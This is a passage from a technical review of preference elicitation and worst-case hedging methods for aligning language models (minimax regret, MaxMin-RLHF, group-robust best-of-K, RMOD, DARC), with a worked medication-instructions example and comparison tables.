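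| What the system knows | Response | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C | 0.20 |
| The user prefers A to D | A | 0.01 |
| The user prefers D to A | D | 0.01 |

A single answer removes nearly all the regret. Asking whether helpfulness has at least 90% of the weight would be much less useful, because after a "no", C would still be the choice and the largest regret would still be 0.20. If two candidates had almost the same scores on every criterion, no question about weights would be worth asking.

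Regan and Boutilier applied this idea to agents that take a sequence of actions. The system begins with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rival policy and the reward function that make this regret largest. It then picks a reward that is still very uncertain and matters a great deal for one of those two policies, and asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range. The answer halves the range, and the system repeats these steps with the new bounds until the remaining regret is acceptable.

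In simulated problems with 50 unknown rewards, the loop found an optimal policy and proved it optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average. It still left 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards, measured by the total width of their ranges. A simpler strategy that always halved the widest range left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the loop asked about only 12% of 900 rewards because it ignored rewards that couldn't change the decision.

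The simulated users always answered correctly. A real user may misread the question about the tablets, and a wrong answer can do more damage than no answer. If someone who cares only about harmlessness chooses A by mistake, their regret is 0.30. If someone who cares only about helpfulness chooses D, it is 0.70. Both are worse than 0.20, the maximum regret from choosing C without asking. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

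### Questions for one decision or for many

The loop can stop early because it needs only enough information for the current decision, but that information may be too little when the options change. Suppose the same user has said they prefer A to D, so their weight on helpfulness is at least 0.3. On their next prompt, response E scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and response F scores 0.5 and 0.6. The user's earlier answer reduced the largest regret to 0.01 for the tablets, but here even the better choice, E, has a largest regret of 0.19. If the system had learned the user's weight on helpfulness to within 0.05, it could keep the regret on this prompt below 0.04.

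In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) chose to learn people's weights because an accurate estimate remains useful as long as the criteria and the person's priorities stay the same. The possible outcomes of a transplant policy, by contrast, change with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice.

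Participants compared pairs of outcomes for the whole transplant system, described by six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. Each answer ruled out some combinations of weights. The algorithm first chose questions that split the remaining combinations through the middle, then used a slower procedure that guarantees a target accuracy if the answers are correct. In simulations, the algorithm needed fewer questions than a version of minimax regret adapted to the same goal.

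The 26 participants answered about 40 questions each, ranging from 17 to 74. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding pairs that participants called too close to decide. Language models given the participants' answers and written explanations predicted these choices no better than the weights did. The researchers removed people who stopped early, after about eight questions on average, so the results apply only to people willing to finish.

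Forty questions may be reasonable for a policy that affects thousands of patients, but few people would answer them before getting help with their tablets. A chatbot could spread the questions over many conversations if the user's priorities stay much the same.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights to produce a single policy, although the weights varied widely. The weight on waiting-list survival, for example, averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. In a simulation with data from 2019, the resulting policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so the detailed weights account for only a small part of the improvement. Asking people carefully about their priorities also didn't settle how to treat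 those who disagree, because the averaged policy doesn't give them any special protection.

### When the system still needs a hedge

A new user has no history and may not want to answer questions. If so, the system has to hedge, for example by using one of the worst-case rules or the single policy that Chidambaram and colleagues' min-max regret method produces for users of unknown type.

A long history can also be misleading, because a user's weights can change with the prompt or because someone else may be using the account. The nurse's account may hold many past requests for full clinical detail, but her father may be the one typing on Sunday evening. In both cases, more examples of the same kind would make the system more confident in the wrong weights.

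Reweighting also fails when the reward model's heads don't cover what the user wants. This may be why HyRe gave no improvement over equal weights on four datasets where the data had changed in ways unrelated to preference. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could supply examples that steer the system towards harmful preferences. A developer can limit this by filtering the examples or by setting a minimum level of harmlessness that a user's history can't lower.

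Partial information can still reduce the largest regret a hedge could incur. Suppose the user's history suggests that helpfulness has a weight between 0.2 and 0.6. Treating the midpoint, 0.4, as the true weight would select A, with a regret of up to 0.10. Minimax regret over the whole range selects C, with a regret of at most 0.08, compared with 0.20 under complete ignorance. But if the history is the nurse's and her father is asking, his weights may lie outside the range, and the 0.08 limit doesn't apply to him.

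## What training-time and inference-time hedges guarantee

Two developers can both promise the user with the old tablets protection against the worst case and mean different things. One trains a policy that maximizes the worst-served group's average score. The other samples several answers to this user's question and returns the one whose lowest score is highest. The first developer can keep the promise and still give this user a poor answer, because the average also includes good answers to other prompts and to other people who ask the same question.

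### The order of averaging and taking the minimum

Pick any criterion $h$. The lowest score of a response cannot exceed its score on $h$:

$$\min_g r_g(x,y)\le r_h(x,y).$$

Averaging both sides over prompts and responses preserves the inequality. It holds for every $h$, including the criterion with the lowest average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g r_g(x,y)\big]\;\le\;\min_g\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

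The two sides are equal only if one criterion is lowest, or tied for lowest, on every response the policy gives. The same argument, applied to responses and then to prompts, puts a third quantity between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\big[\min_g r_g\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_g\mathbb{E}_y[r_g]\big]\;\le\;\min_g\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[r_g].$$

MaxMin-RLHF optimizes the right-hand quantity, minus a KL penalty. Son and colleagues' worst-case training baseline targets the middle quantity, because for each prompt it picks the criterion with the lowest average score across several responses. Group-robust best-of-K targets the left-hand quantity, because it compares individual responses by their lowest scores.

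A developer could also train for the left-hand quantity by using each response's lowest score as its reward. Hedging before deployment therefore doesn't by itself determine the guarantee, which depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. A high value on the left ensures a high value on the right, but not the reverse, as the tablet responses show.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Lower of the two averages | Average lowest score |
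|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| C with probability 4/7, D with probability 3/7 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.314 |
| C with probability 0.74, D with probability 0.26 | 0.570 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

The 4/7 lottery returns C with probability 4/7 and D with probability 3/7. Of all mixtures of the four responses, it has the highest value for the lower of the two average scores. Its average helpfulness is $\tfrac47\times0.70+\tfrac37\times0.20\approx0.486$, and its average harmlessness is $\tfrac47\times0.40+\tfrac37\times0.60\approx0.486$. But C's lower score is 0.40 and D's is 0.20, so the average of the lower scores is only $\tfrac47\times0.40+\tfrac37\times0.20\approx0.314$.

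No lottery can beat B on that last measure, because an average of numbers that are all 0.45 or less cannot exceed 0.45. Randomizing helps only when the guarantee concerns averages. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a chatbot that knows some of a user's features. To maximize expected welfare, the chatbot should give one fixed response to each set of revealed features.

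Researchers studying agents with several objectives drew the same distinction years earlier. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) separates the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of the outcomes, and shows that the two can favour different policies. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which one policy scores (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, while another always scores slightly under 0.5 on both objectives. The first policy averages 0.5 on each objective, but every run leaves one of them at zero.

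### Can a user object to the lottery?

Before the draw, a user with fixed weights has little reason to object to a lottery. The 4/7 lottery has the same average score on both criteria, so its expected value is 0.486 whatever the user's weights. Response B is worth $0.45+0.05w$ to a user who puts weight $w$ on helpfulness, so only users with $w$ above about 0.71 would prefer B to this lottery. Even they would prefer the 74% lottery in the table to B, because its average score is higher on both criteria.

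The objection is stronger when a response must reach a minimum on every criterion. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) uses such minimums as an example of preferences that no weighted sum can represent. If users need at least 0.4 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, B always meets both requirements. The 4/7 lottery meets them on average, but it gives 43% of users D, which fails the helpfulness requirement.

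How often a person will use the system also matters. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging outcomes before judging them when a user's benefit comes from many runs of a policy, and judging each outcome separately when only one run matters to the user. Medical treatment is the standard example of the single-run case. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes that each patient cares about their own outcome and not the overall average. Someone who asks for help with a hundred cover letters can tolerate a few over-cautious replies. The user with the tablets asks only once, so good answers to other people don't make up for a bad one.

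The average lowest score can overstate the problem when the reward functions belong to separate groups. If half the users care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, the average of 0.314 doesn't measure anyone's welfare, because no user experiences the minimum of the two scores. A helpfulness user gets 0.70 or 0.20 from the lottery, and a harmlessness user gets 0.40 or 0.60. A helpfulness user who receives D can still complain that B was available and would have given them 0.50.

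The minimum is a meaningful measure when several groups have to read the same text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) judges a single agreed statement by the participant it serves worst. For a random choice among statements, it uses the ex-ante core, which requires that no coalition could use its proportional share to do better. Always sending B would fail that test in the tablet example, because helpfulness and harmlessness users would both do better on average with the 74% lottery.

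Defenders of lotteries can argue that an equal chance treats users fairly when the available answers favour one kind of user or another. *Fair Prophets* (2026), which studies dividing a limited budget among people whose needs appear over time, distinguishes this kind of fairness from fairness in each realized outcome and finds that the two lead to markedly different policies. An equal chance seems defensible for low-stakes requests. But one bad answer about medication can do lasting damage, so a developer would need a strong reason to accept a known risk of a poor answer when the sample contains a safer one.

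Even a guarantee for each response depends on what counts as one outcome. If the user gets D, complains and then gets A, the conversation averages 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness, although one response scores only 0.20 on one of these objectives and the other only 0.30. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) suggests scoring each step separately when a dangerous combination at one moment matters on its own. This applies to dosage instructions, since the user may act on them before the next message arrives.

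### New groups, new criteria and changing prompts

When a new group appears, every method first needs evidence about what its members want. MaxMin-RLHF and GR-DPO then need another training run, while group-robust best-of-K needs only another reward model. RMOD needs both a reward model and a value function. Son and colleagues trained the value function for one pass through the training data in about eight hours on a single GPU.

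Until the developer makes the change, the old guarantee may still cover the new group in part. Suppose its score for a response never falls more than $\delta$ below some fixed weighted average of the existing criteria. If the response's lowest existing score is $m$, then

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y)\;\ge\;\sum_g w_g r_g(x,y)-\delta\;\ge\;m-\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, response B is worth at least 0.35 to the new group. The same inequality holds for a trained policy, with average scores in place of individual ones. If a group cares about something no existing criterion measures, such as simple wording, its $\delta$ may be so large that the bound is useless.

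Adapting to a new user is easier if they will answer a few questions about their preferences. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) presents UserAlign, which asks users to compare pairs from a fixed pool of responses. The main tests used pools of 20 texts or 40 images. The method kept high win rates when the pool came from a model given only the question, and also when the pool had 1,000 candidates, far too many for a user to read. A developer could draw the pool from a policy trained for the worst case, so that a user who skips the comparisons still gets a hedged answer.

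A trained policy has more trouble handling changes from one prompt to the next. The minimax theorem behind RMOD also applies to MaxMin-RLHF's objective if the policy can be any distribution over responses. The ideal policy is then the best policy for one set of group weights, which stays the same for every prompt. Those weights balance the groups across the whole training set and may not suit anyone who asks about medication.

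The guarantee also depends on which prompts each group sends. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a user's type does not affect which prompts they receive, which is reasonable when researchers assign prompts at random. In deployment, patients and nurses choose what to ask. Suppose a policy scores 0.8 with patients on general questions and 0.3 on questions about medication. If 10% of the training prompts are about medication, its average score with patients is 0.75 in training. That average drops to 0.50 in deployment if 60% of patients' questions are about medication.

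A selector can change its criteria or its limits on the weights for each prompt, but this makes it sensitive to small pieces of evidence. *When to Ask a Question* finds that under a maximin goal the best response can vary sharply with what the user has revealed, depending on the preferences of the least likely user. In the tablet example, the selector sends B when every weighting is possible. If a technical term in the prompt leads the system to infer that helpfulness has at least 40% of the weight, it switches to A, whose lowest possible score under that limit is 0.54.

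### When no good compromise is available

Selection can only guarantee the best of the sampled candidates. If the sample contains only A and D, group-robust best-of-K still returns the full instructions with almost no warning. With the response probabilities used earlier (60% for A, 5% for B, 25% for C and 10% for D), a sample of four contains neither B nor C about 24% of the time.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses the general problem of returning the least bad of several unacceptable responses. It adds an outside option to the preference data, so that the reward model learns which responses are good enough as well as which are better. At inference, the system samples in small batches and stops once a response clears a threshold. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced reliability failures by 70% when tuned for safety, and raised average speed by more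 than 22% on film reviews when tuned for speed.

The same idea would also work with a worst-case rule. A developer could require a response's lowest score to be at least 0.35, which B and C meet, and sample four more responses if none in the first batch qualified. The chance of finding neither B nor C after two batches is about 6%, in which case the system could ask a question or refer the user to a person. An outside option for each criterion would also give the reward models a meaningful zero point, although their units could still differ.

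Training can make a rare compromise more common, but the reference model still limits how common it can become. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of one response against another by at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ relative to the reference model, where $\Delta$ is the highest reward minus the lowest. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives an example with $\beta=1$ and a maximum reward of 2, where the factor is about 7.4. Giving the full reward to the user's favourite response barely helps if the reference model almost never produces it, and it can be better to reward other good responses that are already fairly common.

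With these settings, training could raise a compromise's probability from 1 in 10,000 under the reference model to about 7 in 10,000, less than the 16 in 10,000 that best-of-16 allows. If $\beta$ were 0.1 and rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the limit on this increase would be a factor of about 22,000, and the compromise could become the most likely answer. But training has to sample the compromise before it can reinforce it. With eight samples per visit to the prompt, the compromise would appear about once in 1,250 visits, or more often if the policy learned to write such answers from similar prompts.

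### Distilling a selector into a model

A distilled model that copied its selector perfectly would produce each response with the same probability as the selector does, so every average would stay the same, including the average lowest score. But the distilled model generates only one response and doesn't compare it with others, so an imitation error reaches the user.

Average results can hide such errors. With 16 samples, group-robust best-of-K returns A to the user only about 0.3% of the time, and its average lowest score is 0.428. Suppose the copy imitates the selector on 90% of requests and behaves like the reference model on the other 10%. The average lowest score drops only to 0.417, but the share of users who get A rises about twentyfold, to 6.3%.

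Son and colleagues distilled RMOD into a model trained on responses to 16,000 prompts. The distilled model's judged win rate came close to RMOD's, but its worst-case reward, as measured by the reward models, was 1.00, compared with 1.27 for RMOD and 1.12 for decoding with equal weights. It may have learned general features of good answers without the finer adjustments that raise the lowest reward on each prompt. It also has no reward weights for a developer to inspect or change.

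If a distilled model perfectly imitates best-of-16, picking the best of four of its responses by the same rule is equivalent to picking the best of 64 from the original model. In the tablet example, this raises the chance of sending B from 56% to 96%. It also brings back the risk from larger samples, because the four candidates were already selected once using reward models that may be wrong.

### The main methods compared

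The guarantees below apply to reward-model scores or training losses and assume that these represent users correctly. "Prompt only" means that the system needs no information about the user beyond the prompt and no scores for candidate answers.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Decision rule | Time of hedging | Needed at inference | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Groups inferred from users' choices | Highest worst-group average | Training | Prompt only | Best worst-group average, minus the KL penalty, if training finds the optimum |
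| GR-DPO | Labelled groups | Smallest worst-group loss | Training | Prompt and group label | Largest average loss approaches its minimum, proved for convex losses |
| MPO | Listed preferences, each with its own policy | Smallest worst gap from those policies | Before deployment, by mixing policies | Prompt and the component policies | Smallest worst average gap for complete responses; approximate token by token |
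| MinMax Regret Aggregation | Hidden types of user | Smallest worst average regret | Training | Prompt only | Proved for affine combinations of the types' policies; the lightweight version is an approximation |
| Group-robust best-of-K | All weights over listed criteria | Highest lowest score | Inference, once per response | Candidates and their scores | Highest lowest score in the sample |
| RMOD | All weights over listed criteria | Highest value under worst-case weights | Inference, at every block | Candidate blocks and predicted scores | Balanced predicted averages for the ideal random policy; no minimum for the finished response |
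| DARC | Raters in different proportions | Highest entropic score | Inference, once per response | Several ratings or scores per candidate | Highest entropic score in the sample |
| SITAlign | None; thresholds replace weights | Best primary score that meets the thresholds | Inference, at every token | Predicted scores and thresholds | Approximate limits on expected scores |
| MOD | None; the user supplies weights | Highest weighted score | No hedge | The user's weights and one policy per criterion | Approximately the best policy for those weights |

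### Direct comparisons and evidence of use

Per-response selection does less well under an outside judge than its guarantee suggests. Son and colleagues used four rules to choose among complete responses from gemma-2-2b-it, and GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 1,024 prompts. The table gives the worst-case win rates against the reference model.

| Rule for choosing a response | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ |
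|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lowest score | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |

The worst-case rule scored below equal weights at every sample size, even though the measure was designed to reward a high lowest score. At $K=16$ it trailed by 4.4 points, about twice the standard error of the difference if the results were independent. A rule that ignored harmlessness scored higher than both. Son and colleagues blame overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model. The worst-case rule is vulnerable to this because it gives the most weight to whichever criterion scores lowest, even when that criterion's reward model is the least reliable.

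RMOD's 59.1% win rate also comes from GPT-4o's judgments, and it is only 0.6 points higher than the rate for choosing complete responses by helpfulness alone. The fine-tuned models in that test weighted the criteria equally, so the test provides little evidence about how a policy trained for the worst case would compare with a robust selector.

Zou and colleagues come closest to using human raters to compare training with selection. The better of the two robust versions of DPO they tested, combined with ordinary best-of-K, had an average rating of 8.17, compared with 8.08 for DARC-$\epsilon$ without that training. On the worst 10% of prompts, DARC-$\epsilon$ was ahead, 7.62 to 7.20, and raters disagreed less about its responses. Using both gave 8.72 on the most disputed prompts, compared with 8.34 for DARC-$\epsilon$ alone and 8.25 for the training alone. But that training protects against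 mislabelled comparisons, not unknown preference weights. They also tested DARC with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is small by current standards, and again found the largest gains on disputed prompts.

Votes from real users support hedging in a different setting. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, to choose the probabilities of sending users to different finished models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about which model was better 42–47% of the time, mostly because preferences differed between English and other languages. Larger uncertainty sets raised the worst-served group's win rate on votes not used in the calculation, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. This is good evidence that hedging can help real groups on average,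 but a lottery over models does not guarantee any user a minimum quality of answer.

None of the sources consulted compares a trained worst-case policy with a per-response selector on real users whose preference weights are unknown, using the same reward models and similar amounts of computation. None includes a developer's statement that a deployed model uses a worst-case, minimax-regret or entropic rule across users or criteria. Lambert remarks that expensive chat services use techniques related to best-of-K, which is evidence that developers deploy selection, but not that they use it to hedge against unknown preferences.
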